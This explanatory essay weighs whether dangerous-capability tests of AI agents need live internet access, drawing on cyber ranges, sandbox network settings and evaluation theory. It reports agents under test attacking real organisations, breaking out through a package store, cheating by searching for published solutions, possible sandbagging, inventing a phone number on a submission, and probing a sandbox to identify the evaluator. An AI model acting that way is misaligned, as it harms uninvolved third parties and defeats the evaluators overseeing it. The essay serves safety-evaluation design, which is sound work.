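# Does testing AI agents for dangerous capabilities require giving them real-world access?

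## What these assessments test, and how much access an agent can be given

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether an AI system could do something seriously harmful if it, or the person using it, tried. AI companies run these tests on their own models, generally before release, and government institutes and private evaluators run them too. Many of the systems tested are now agents, which are AI models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that work through many steps on their own, using the result of each step to decide the next. A test has to give an agent something to act on, which may be a replica built by the evaluator or the live internet, with other people's computers and accounts on it. Real-world access here means an agent's ability, while being tested, to reach systems, services or people that exist outside the test. The question of how much real-world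 access a good test needs became pressing in the summer of 2026, when several agents under test attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says these tests examine what a model enables a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. A skill becomes dangerous when it weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. Obstacles differ by actor. A state programme already has the money, staff and laboratories that a lone novice lacks, so the same test score can mean quite different risks depending on who has the model.

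Developers and governments both base decisions on the results. Anthropic uses its cyber results to design a model's safeguards and to judge how it can release the model safely. In an August statement on outside testing, OpenAI (2026) describes independent tests as a way to understand risks before deployment. A high score is also a reason to guard the model itself against theft, since a thief would get the capability without the safeguards. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, said that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses the evidence to inform regulation and large policy decisions and to work out specific advice for people who defend computer networks. AISI often has only a short time to study a new model before release. Misjudging a model's capabilities can put a dangerous model on sale or keep a useful one from the defenders who need it.

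Capability is what a model is able to do, and propensity is what it tends to do. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats tests of the two as different kinds of evaluation. They are easy to confuse in a cyber test, because the evaluator tells the agent to attack. An agent that breaks into the machine named in its instructions has shown capability, but it has also obeyed. If it then breaks into a machine that nobody mentioned, that is some evidence about propensity, even though the evaluator did not set out to collect any. CSIS makes a similar distinction about harm, noting that a model can be dangerous while doing exactly what a malicious user asks, and that a disobedient model may be unable to hurt anyone. The two kinds of test also need different environments. Measuring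 capability requires a target that is difficult in the right ways, while measuring propensity requires a situation in which the agent behaves as it would outside a test. It is far from obvious that the same amount of access serves both purposes.

### Three families of test

In cyber tests, evaluators see whether an agent can find weaknesses in computer systems, exploit them, move from one machine to the next and take data. This is the most developed family of tests. An attack on a computer happens entirely online, so an evaluator can stage all of it, and software can often check whether it worked.

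Tests of long-running autonomy measure the more general ability to keep working towards a goal for hours or days without help. The tasks are often harmless in themselves. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent evaluator, publishes a much-cited graph of the "time horizons" of successive models, meaning the length of task each can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. Evaluators care about this result because the same persistence and ability to recover from errors would help an agent carry out a harmful project.

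The third family of tests assesses autonomous replication, meaning whether an agent could obtain money and computers and run copies of itself without human help. These tests give evaluators the strongest reason to use outside services, because an agent has to get money and rented computers from someone else.

### How evaluators build a cyber test

Most cyber testing began with capture-the-flag tasks, borrowed from competitions for human hackers. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, on a vulnerable machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Grading is easy because a program only has to compare two strings. Anthropic's first cyber evaluations, in February 2025, used Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges. Ghanem describes several drawbacks of the format. Results are all or nothing unless the evaluator adds checkpoints. Players post their solutions online. Most tasks run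 only on Linux, with a handful of machines that can all connect to one another, few false leads, and no one watching for intruders.

AISI therefore moved towards cyber ranges. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines that resembles a real organisation's, with firewalls between its parts and, in more ambitious designs, monitoring software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", in which agents must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents in the original evaluation had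 attack tools available in a virtualised environment, including those of Kali Linux, a standard collection for security testers. A newer public set of ranges, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), has agents exploit real web vulnerabilities, move through enterprise-like networks and alter their attack code to get past a machine's defences.

In either format, the agent's commands normally run in a sandbox, an isolated computer or set of computers. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the usual arrangement, in which the AI model runs outside the sandbox and the testing software passes its commands in and carries the results back. AISI grades isolation on three things: which tools the agent may use, how well the sandbox protects the computer that hosts it, and what the agent can reach over the network. These vary independently, so an agent that has no way to damage the evaluator's machines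 may still have been given open internet access. A report that a test was sandboxed therefore gives little information about the agent's real-world access.

An agent whose sandbox has no internet connection may still receive pages from the web, because some model providers run web searches for the model on their own servers. METR has a separate setting for allowing this in its locked-down tests.

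### Drawing out full ability

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may have had poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Evaluators try to rule out these other explanations through elicitation, which includes rewriting prompts, supplying better tools and allowing more attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that results without elicitation can badly misestimate what a model can do. The number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, makes a large difference by itself. On "The Last Ones", AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Kapoor and colleagues would also let a person step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. These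 evaluators want an upper bound on what an agent can do, because something it can do today only with a generous budget and a little help may soon be commonplace, and institutions need time to prepare before then.

Elicitation also explains why evaluators often switch off cyber classifiers, the filters that developers fit to many of their released models to block hacking-related use. AISI does so as a trusted testing partner. OpenAI (2026) says in its July account of a security incident that it ran its internal test without them to estimate the models' maximal cyber capabilities. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If a filter stops an agent at the third step of a 32-step attack, the evaluator learns about the filter but can't tell how the agent would have handled the remaining 29 steps.

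A model still has its built-in safety training when its classifiers are switched off, as was the case in the runs that Anthropic reviewed after the incidents. But the company concedes that testing without the outer safeguards is safe only when the evaluator contains the test properly. An agent under test often has fewer restraints than the same model has when a customer uses it, so containment has to prevent harm that the filters would otherwise block. The choice of network access therefore matters more than it would for an ordinary product.

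### Realism is one thing and access another

Realism is how closely a test resembles the situation it is meant to represent. Evaluators want realism so that their results will also hold in real conditions, a property the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls external validity. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their evaluations have external validity. People tend to confuse "realistic" with "connected to the real world", and much of the case for giving agents live access relies on that confusion.

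Kapoor and colleagues classify tests along five dimensions. One is openness, which means involving live users, services or platforms, and another is complexity and duration. A task can be long and complex without being open. In one project, Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) that could compile the Linux kernel. This long and demanding piece of real engineering cost about $20,000 and took place entirely inside a sandbox.

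A sealed test can also use real components. According to Ghanem, AISI builds its ranges by running virtual machines on its own servers and installing ordinary commercial software on them without the security updates. The agent has to find and exploit the same flaws that an attacker would find in an office that had neglected its updates, though no real office, staff or customers are involved.

A test can also be unrealistic and still give the agent real-world access. For example, an evaluator could plant a flag on a toy server and leave the sandbox's internet connection open. The task would not resemble any real attack, yet the agent could reach companies' systems around the world. The open connection would add danger but hardly any information about what the agent can do.

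A test can also be realistic in some respects but not others. A range can closely match a real company's software but not its defences. AISI says this about its own ranges, which had no active defenders when it tested Mythos Preview. Evaluators therefore need to identify which feature of the real situation is missing, and whether a live connection would supply that feature or a different one, rather than ask whether the test is realistic overall.

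### The degrees of access

Access also comes in degrees, which correspond roughly to settings on real testing platforms. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the documentation for its platform Hawk, is a useful guide because it explains what each setting permits and what it fails to stop. The order below depends more on who bears the risk than on how many network addresses the agent can reach.

At the closed end, the agent has no network access beyond the test. Hawk works this way by default, with sandboxes that can reach only the other machines in the same test and an address-lookup service. The agent gains access only to what the evaluator has put inside, though that may be an entire simulated company. The evaluator is the party exposed. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test in which the institute placed an open-source agent called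 OpenClaw in a sandbox, at first with no outside connection except a relay to the language model, and told it to find out what it could. The agent identified AISI by name and worked out an employee's full name. A sealed environment may also have a connection that the evaluator didn't intend. Anthropic's three incidents took place in tests that the company believed to be offline.

At the next level of access, the agent can install programs from an internal store of software packages. Modern software depends on many public libraries, and an agent without them may fail at a task for reasons unrelated to skill. OpenAI used this arrangement in a test where the models' only network access was to software on the company's own systems that fetched packages from public registries and kept copies. Because the store sits between the agent and the internet, outsiders are protected only if the store is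 secure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

An approved list lets the agent contact particular outside sites directly, such as a package registry or a library of documentation. Hawk's strict setting requires the evaluator to name each site exactly. Its standard proxy, the program that relays the traffic, accepts only requests that read from the site, with a few exceptions for copying code from sites such as GitHub, so an agent can download a project but not upload changes to it. The agent's actions can affect the operators of the listed sites, and how much depends on how strictly it is limited to reading. METR warns that under some of its other network settings, an agent could still send data to an approved site, for example by uploading to a package index. Strangers install software from package indexes, so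 an upload could affect people well beyond the site's operator. Even under a strict read-only rule, an agent can send out information the evaluator would prefer to keep private, because a request for a page includes some text that can contain it.

An agent that can read the open web can use the same manuals, reports of known flaws, published attack code and explanations as a human attacker. It can also find the answers to the test if someone has posted them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists searching for benchmark solutions online among the common ways models cheat, and recommends disabling internet access where it is not essential. Kapoor and colleagues add that the web grows, so a test repeated a year later is no longer the same test. The first risk of this level of access is therefore that the result will be invalid. Another is that the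 agent will read a hostile page, which can contain instructions aimed at AI systems.

Read-only access is also harder to grant than it sounds. On Hawk, the rule that limits an agent to read requests works when the evaluator has named the sites it can reach. When the evaluator opens the whole internet, the usual setup has no such rule and keeps no log of requests, according to METR's documentation. An evaluator who only wanted the agent to look things up may therefore have also given it the next degree of access, beyond reading.

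At the next degree of access, the agent can send data and create accounts, so it can register, publish, pay and write to people as a user does. The App Store project needed this access because the agent had to complete Apple's forms, publish a privacy policy and take the app through Apple's review, steps that no sandboxed coding exercise would have included. The agent also invented a phone number for the review, and the app still went live. This degree of access exposes the platforms and their other users to risk. Platform employees, for example, spend working time on a submission without knowing that it is part of an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their results four weeks before first making them public, which was considerate, but they did so after the app had been submitted.

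Agents can be tested on live systems whose owners consent, much as companies hire outsiders to attack them in ordinary security work. These systems were not built for the test, so they have accumulated oddities and may have staff who respond. METR's rules allow for such engagements. In cyber tests, the agent must not reach the public internet or the surrounding infrastructure unless the engagement explicitly includes them, and the evaluator can open access only to named targets. The agent can reach fewer addresses than it could by browsing the web, but the stakes are higher because it is there to attack. The owner accepts that risk within an agreed scope, which defines the systems the agent may touch and the actions it may take. The owner's customers, whose records may be on the same machines, usually have not consented.

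The next degree of access extends to people and systems that never agreed to take part. An agent with this access faces the same conditions a criminal would, including careless companies and overworked volunteers, so no test could be more realistic. None of the evaluators involved in the 2026 incidents meant to authorise it. Their agents gained it through a misconfiguration, a breach, or a connection opened for another purpose. Any harm falls on strangers, who may not notice it. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents, the two that the company had reached by the time it published had not detected the intrusion.

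### A mocked payment processor and a range with downloads

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can rent a server, which involves a payment processor, the company that takes card details and moves the money. The evaluator builds a mocked service, a simulation that accepts the same requests as the real processor and returns the same confirmations and errors, but moves no money. The agent has no real-world access, and the test's realism depends entirely on how carefully the evaluator builds the mock. If the real processor sometimes declines a card or requires a code from a phone, a good mock does too, and an agent that can handle it has shown most of what the evaluator wanted to see.

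The mock will lack whatever its builder did not think of. For example, someone building a mocked App Store would have had to guess whether the review process would catch the invented phone number, and a wrong guess either way would have distorted the result. Replacing the mock with a real processor and a prepaid card removes that guesswork for the payment step. But it also raises the agent's access to the degree at which it sends data and holds accounts, and it runs the experiment through a real company's fraud checks. If the server on offer is fictional anyway, only the payment step becomes more realistic, and the rest of the task remains artificial.

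The second case took place in July 2026, when AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. The targets were simulated, and the agents' goal was to obtain a planted flag. The live connection therefore made only the attacker's choice of tools more realistic, but it gave agents every level of access, including access to people who had not agreed to take part. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. According to OpenAI, one of whose models took part, the task prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not tell them how they could use the internet.

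Read-only access to an approved list of sources would seem to be enough for downloading public tools. Having no connection at all would seem to be enough too, since "The Last Ones" came with its attack tools already installed. AISI was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and has since begun building them into its ranges. On these facts, the open connection gave far more access than AISI's stated purpose required.

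However, an approved list contains the tools that the evaluator expected the agent to want, and AISI had observed a year earlier that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need in a long task. A human attacker who runs into an unfamiliar system finds a tool suited to it. If a capable agent would do the same, and if that is a large part of what makes it dangerous, then a test with a fixed toolkit will understate the danger, and the evaluator will not easily know by how much.

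## The argument that real access is required, premise by premise

The problem with a fixed toolkit is one example of a broader objection some evaluators have to sealed tests. Dan Lahav is the chief executive of Irregular, a testing company whose misconfigurations had accidentally let models onto the internet. In August 2026 he argued that measuring a model's capabilities means getting it "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". According to *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal, Lahav and others suggested that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. AISI had similarly said that it used an open connection in its July tests to match "what a capable human attacker could do".

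Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. An assessment should establish what an agent could do outside the test.
2. Sealed environments and mocked services systematically understate this.
3. No stand-in can supply what they leave out.
4. The information is worth the exposure of outside people and systems.

The conclusion is that evaluators should give agents real access.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that evaluators can't know how dangerous an agent is without giving it real access, but not that they should give it that access. Similarly, an ethics committee can agree that only a trial on people would reveal a drug's effects and still refuse the trial. The conclusion that evaluators should grant access also requires premise 4, that the information is worth the exposure. An evaluator who rejects premise 4 can keep the agent sealed and report the result with its uncertainty.

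Since the incidents, evaluators and developers have mostly left the first three premises alone and attached conditions to the fourth. AISI explained that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It now requires someone to justify each grant of access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident, and that by 1 October it was able to resume most evaluation activity, with tighter controls. During the pause, it went without the information those evaluations would have provided. OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests to enable internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes a sealed environment the default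 for cyber tests but allows that some may require the internet. For models it has not yet released, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. Anthropic gives no example of a test that needs internet access, so its guidance does not settle premises 2 and 3.

### Why realism matters most for reassuring results

An agent that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do at least that much. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest cyber range to date in every completed run. The range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. Testers don't need to give the models access to a real company's network to learn that they can find their own route through a reasonably well-secured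 one.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed Zero Energy in every attempt. It probably lacks the ability, but the range may instead have lacked something the model would have used in a real attack. So premise 2, that sealed settings understate ability, matters mainly when an agent fails and an evaluator wants to treat the failure as reassurance.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, APIsec Research Labs, 2026) gives a way to calculate the difference. A success multiplies the odds that the agent is capable by p/q, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q), where p is the chance that a capable agent succeeds in the test and q is the chance that an incapable one appears to succeed, perhaps through a grading error.

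Suppose that p is 90% and q is 1%. One success multiplies the odds by 90, and one failure divides them by about 10, so both results are informative. Now suppose the sealed environment lacks a tool that capable agents usually depend on, and p falls to 20%. A success still multiplies the odds by 20, but a failure divides them by only about 1.2, so it provides almost no evidence.

Repeated runs in the same environment are not independent, because they all lack the same tool. Ten independent failures at these rates would divide the odds by more than eight, but even a thousand runs without the tool would leave an evaluator with the same doubt.

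Kaur also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing every clean result. Suppose an evaluator uses 520 prompts to distinguish a model that produces harmful output on 1% of prompts from one that does so half as often. Finding no harmful output is then 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits, as finding a single harmful output. Failing a test is good evidence that an agent lacks a capability when a capable agent would very probably have passed. Evaluators can partly check this, for example by having human experts attempt the task with the agent's tools. Anthropic asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. It does this for safety, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other ways through, but the check also rules out impossible tasks as a cause of failure.

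### The upper-bound problem

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue more broadly that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. Their main example is a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. Another team then built better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools, and the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached a model's limit. More training or a new way of using the model might always turn a failure into a success, and an agent might also learn a missing skill during a task.

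Some evaluators have said the same of their own work. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, an early METR study of autonomous replication, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) cautioned that their results did not set an upper bound on a model's risk, because other people could fine-tune the model (train it further) for the purpose or build a better agent around it.

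This supports real access only weakly, because real access would remove only one of the reasons to doubt a failure. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 100% came from better scaffolding and more attempts, with no live target involved. If a failure in a sealed test can't set an upper bound on an agent's abilities, neither can a failure on the open internet, where the agent may also have had poor scaffolding or too few attempts. A live connection also wouldn't stop a model from sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test.

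The bound that evaluators need also depends on the risk. For misuse, they only need to draw out more ability than any likely attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle but doubt that current evaluations achieve it. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it for hacking. These might make up for the lack of an internet connection, and they expose no outsiders as long as nobody steals the model. The risk from an agent acting on its own is harder to bound, because the agent might use abilities that no evaluator had drawn out.

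### Two tests with the same score

Premise 2 makes a claim about direction, namely that sealed and mocked settings give scores that are too low. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a benchmark can overestimate and underestimate at once, because its scores mix the ability of interest with artefacts of the test environment. A simple formula separates the two effects:

measured ability = true ability − what the setting withholds + what the setting makes easier

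True ability here means how well the agent would do against real targets with the resources a real attacker would give it. Premise 2 is the claim that test settings regularly hurt an agent's performance more by what they withhold than they help it by what they make easier.

Suppose two evaluators each test a different agent in a sealed range. Each score estimates the percentage of real company networks the agent could break into, and both evaluators treat 50 as the danger threshold. Test A has realistic defences but gives the agent a small, fixed set of tools. Test B gives the agent most of the tools an attacker would want, but its network has planted flaws and nobody watching for intruders.

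| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| True ability | 60 | 30 |
| What the setting withholds | −20 | −10 |
| What the setting makes easier | +5 | +25 |
| Measured ability | 45 | 45 |

Both agents score 45, so both evaluators would report a result just under the threshold. Test A's score is 15 points too low, so it misses a dangerous agent, while Test B's is 15 points too high. The evaluators can't tell from the score which error occurred.

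Now suppose both evaluators open an internet connection, and it restores everything the settings had withheld. Test A's score rises to 65, which is closer to the truth and on the right side of the threshold. Test B's score rises to 55, so a fairly weak agent now looks dangerous, and the error has grown from 15 points to 25. Test B's two errors had partly cancelled out, and the connection corrected only one. Making a test more realistic in one respect can therefore make its result less accurate.

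A live internet connection can also make test tasks easier. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that 37.1% of passes on a set of hacking tasks involved cheating, which included searching the internet for published solutions.

The formula is a simplification because the two effects may not be additive, and they depend on the agent. A missing specialised tool may greatly reduce what a strong agent can do, but it has no effect on a weak agent that would never look for it. This supports premise 2, because sealed tests may understate ability most for the strongest agents, which matter most. It also means a correction worked out on this year's models may be too small for next year's.

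"Systematically" is the word in premise 2 that needs the most support. How often tests err in the direction the premise requires is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs by field. For chemical and biological risks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear whether evaluations underestimate or overestimate the danger, partly because they generally test single tools and real projects might combine several. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden dangerous capability. In cyber testing, there are large effects in both directions.

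### What a stand-in would have to supply

Premise 3, that no stand-in can supply what a sealed setting leaves out, is false as a universal claim. If a range lacks a common attack tool, for example, the evaluator can install it. Anyone defending the premise has to argue for it separately for each missing feature, and it is most plausible for two kinds of feature.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) says that tests of manipulation, unlike many other dangerous-capability tests, are realistic only with human participants. But the participants can be volunteers, so a test can include unscripted human reactions without letting the agent contact strangers.

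The other kind of omission is anything the evaluator has not thought of and so cannot build in. This is the strongest support for premise 3, but it justifies less access than the argument's conclusion suggests. If live runs are meant to discover what the sealed version lacks, a few closely watched ones might be enough. The evaluator could then build what they revealed into the sealed version and use that for the remaining runs. Justifying routine access would require a further reason, such as omissions that keep changing or that no one can reproduce even after seeing them.

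### Thresholds and safety margins

Premise 1, that an assessment should establish what an agent could do outside the test, seems the easiest of the four to accept, but many decisions based on these tests require much less. For example, a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards has to know whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and may be able to find that out without predicting how the model would perform outside the test.

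Kinniment and colleagues chose 12 tasks, such as setting up a language model on a rented server, that they judged easier than replicating under messy real conditions. An agent capable of replication should have solved most or all of them. The four agents they built from GPT-4 and Claude models solved only the easiest, and the team concluded that these agents were far from capable of replication. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* calls this kind of reasoning an indirect inability argument, in which the evaluator shows that a model lacks some skill the dangerous action requires. The gap in difficulty between the test and the real task acts as a safety margin, so the evaluator does not have to remove every error from the test.

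The formula gives the size of the margin. If evaluators can argue that a sealed test lowers an agent's score by at most 20 points, then an agent that scores below 30 has a true ability below the threshold of 50. Under this rule, neither of the agents that scored 45 would pass as safe. Evaluators would catch the dangerous agent in test A but would also wrongly flag the weak one in test B. Many developers would accept that false alarm if the alternative was an attack on a stranger's network.

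Someone still has to justify the 20 points, which is a claim about how the test differs from the world, so the objection weakens premise 1 but does not refute it. Evaluators need to know roughly how wrong the test could be, which is easier than knowing what the agent would do, and they do not have to rely on live runs to find out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for relying almost exclusively on behavioural tests to argue that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers do not share). Traditional safety engineering supports such claims with several types of evidence, including formal analysis, operational experience and independent assessment. A live run is another behavioural test, so it would add realism but not a different type of evidence.

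Margins also shrink as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results gave little assurance about the next generation of models. Barnett and Thiergart write that developers have relied on a "safety buffer", the expectation that a model will show weaker warning signs before it becomes dangerous. The buffer fails if the warning signs and the dangerous capability appear together, or so close together that a model moves from one to the other between rounds of tests.

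Once an agent can solve the easier tasks, evaluators can no longer use them to rule out danger. They have to use tasks close to the threshold, where an error of 15 points can reverse the verdict. A live run is unnecessary if the agent fails tasks far below the threshold, or if it has already shown it is dangerous by succeeding at a simulated attack as hard as a real one. When evaluators are trying to rule out danger, real access can change the decision only for agents that pass the easy tests and narrowly fail the hard ones.

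## Cyber tests: what sealed networks leave out and what they make easier

Premise 2, the claim that sealed tests understate ability, is easiest to check in hacking, because evaluators have tried agents on small puzzles, simulated companies and a few real networks. Leaving a feature of real networks out of a test can lower or raise an agent's score, so evaluators need to check each omission separately.

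### Why AISI moved from puzzles to simulated companies

People who design competition puzzles leave out whatever would bore the players. According to Ghanem, that includes much of an intruder's real work, such as exploring an unfamiliar network and backtracking from dead ends. AISI wanted to measure this tedious work because models probably get stuck on it.

Its ranges therefore needed a coherent story that ran across many machines. Ghanem gave the example of a document in one part of a network that reveals how another part is laid out. AISI also wanted to check more than whether the agent had found a string, such as whether it had moved data out of the network or could disrupt emulated industrial equipment. Few existing ranges were suitable, because most train people and tend to steer the player towards a single weakness. The engineers who could build better ones are busy defending real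 networks, which Ghanem thought was probably a good thing.

In April 2026 AISI added that even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, but finished "The Last Ones", which tests a multi-step attack, in only three of ten attempts.

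A difference in reliability that barely affects results on a single puzzle can decide the outcome of a long attack, which helps to explain the gap. An agent that had a 95% chance of completing each of the range's 32 steps, and could not retry, would finish the whole attack 19% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish 52% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since real agents do retry and some steps are much harder than others.

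Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a benchmark of complete attack scenarios, describes the same pattern. Models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk". On this evidence, though, such tests would overstate what a model can do in an attack, because they hide these failures.

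A comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, supports the same conclusion. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but only matched Opus 4.5, a model three months older, on the longer ranges.

### Results on "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges.

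| Model | "The Last Ones", completed runs out of 10 | "Cooling Tower", completed runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | 3 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two completions for GPT-5.5, following AISI's first announcement, but AISI's later post reported three. A difference of one means little with ten runs per model.

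Counting completions also hides partial progress. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", against 16 for Opus 4.6. On "Cooling Tower" it got stuck in the office-computing part of the network and did not reach the industrial systems, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking them. This is a weakness of long chains as tests, because an agent that lacks a tool it needs at an early step also fails every later step.

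AISI said the first Mythos Preview result showed that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems after being given access to the network. The ranges had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alert. AISI said this made them easier targets than real networks, and that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

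Of the ways its tests understate models' abilities, AISI documents the token limit most clearly. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks so that it can compare them over time, and it acknowledges that this makes them look weaker. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too. An evaluator can correct this error by paying for more tokens, without connecting anything to the internet.

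GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since solved the harder Zero Energy range, but open-weight models are some way behind. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed the Chinese open-weight model significantly below the leading models. Kimi K3 still completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

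All of these results come from simulated targets, but the networks may not have been sealed. AISI did not say in its two posts on Mythos Preview whether agents on the ranges could reach the internet. It has since described testing models with open internet access, including on the ranges in July 2026. The results are good evidence of how an artificial target affects a score, but they don't show what an agent loses when the evaluator cuts off internet access.

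### Agents and professionals on a live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison with a real network. A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner authorises to find its weaknesses. The target was the computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (separate sections), five of which were closed to the public. The team paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours of work. It also tested six existing agents and two versions of its own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models and a separate component checks their findings. People and agents used the same kind of machine, running Kali Linux, and started with a student's level of access.

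Each flaw earned points for its severity and for the skill needed to find and exploit it. The better version of ARTEMIS, which combined several companies' models, submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid. It came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would have come third by number of valid findings alone. Lin and colleagues caution that the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests.

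The existing agents did much worse, often for reasons that had little to do with hacking skill. Two of them refused the task, and a third stalled while exploring the network. OpenAI's Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. ARTEMIS used some of the same underlying models but never refused, and it ran for 16 hours, though the team scored only the first ten hours.

Lin and colleagues also compared GPT-5's results on Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks inside two different agents:

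| Agent running GPT-5 | Success on Cybench | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 |

The team attributed the small difference on Cybench to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high with the same model. An evaluator who had seen only the Cybench results would have concluded that the choice of agent software hardly mattered and missed most of what GPT-5 could do on a large network. This is the study's best support for premise 2. However, ARTEMIS gained its advantage by planning and keeping track of a long, branching job, and a large enough simulated network would also require that. Lin and colleagues plan to build replicas of the environment so others can repeat the test.

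They also conclude, more broadly, that existing benchmarks omit important complexities of real networks, because leading models scored around 50% or less on them while criminals and spies were already using AI successfully. This inference is weak because an attacker can choose easy targets, try again after a failure and do the hardest parts by hand, so a model that solves only half of a set of difficult puzzles may still be very useful.

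A member of the research team watched every agent session in real time and could kill the agent's process, shut down its machine or cut its network connection. A member of the university's IT department watched the network's logs. The rules prohibited phishing and other deception of staff, actions that might interrupt services, and any contact with outside suppliers or cloud providers. None of the agents went out of scope.

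These precautions also made the test less realistic. The IT staff knew about it and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked, so the agents again faced no real defence. The agents also had no people or suppliers to target. In these respects the live network was no more realistic than one of AISI's ranges. Its advantages were its size and the oddities that had built up over years of people installing things on it.

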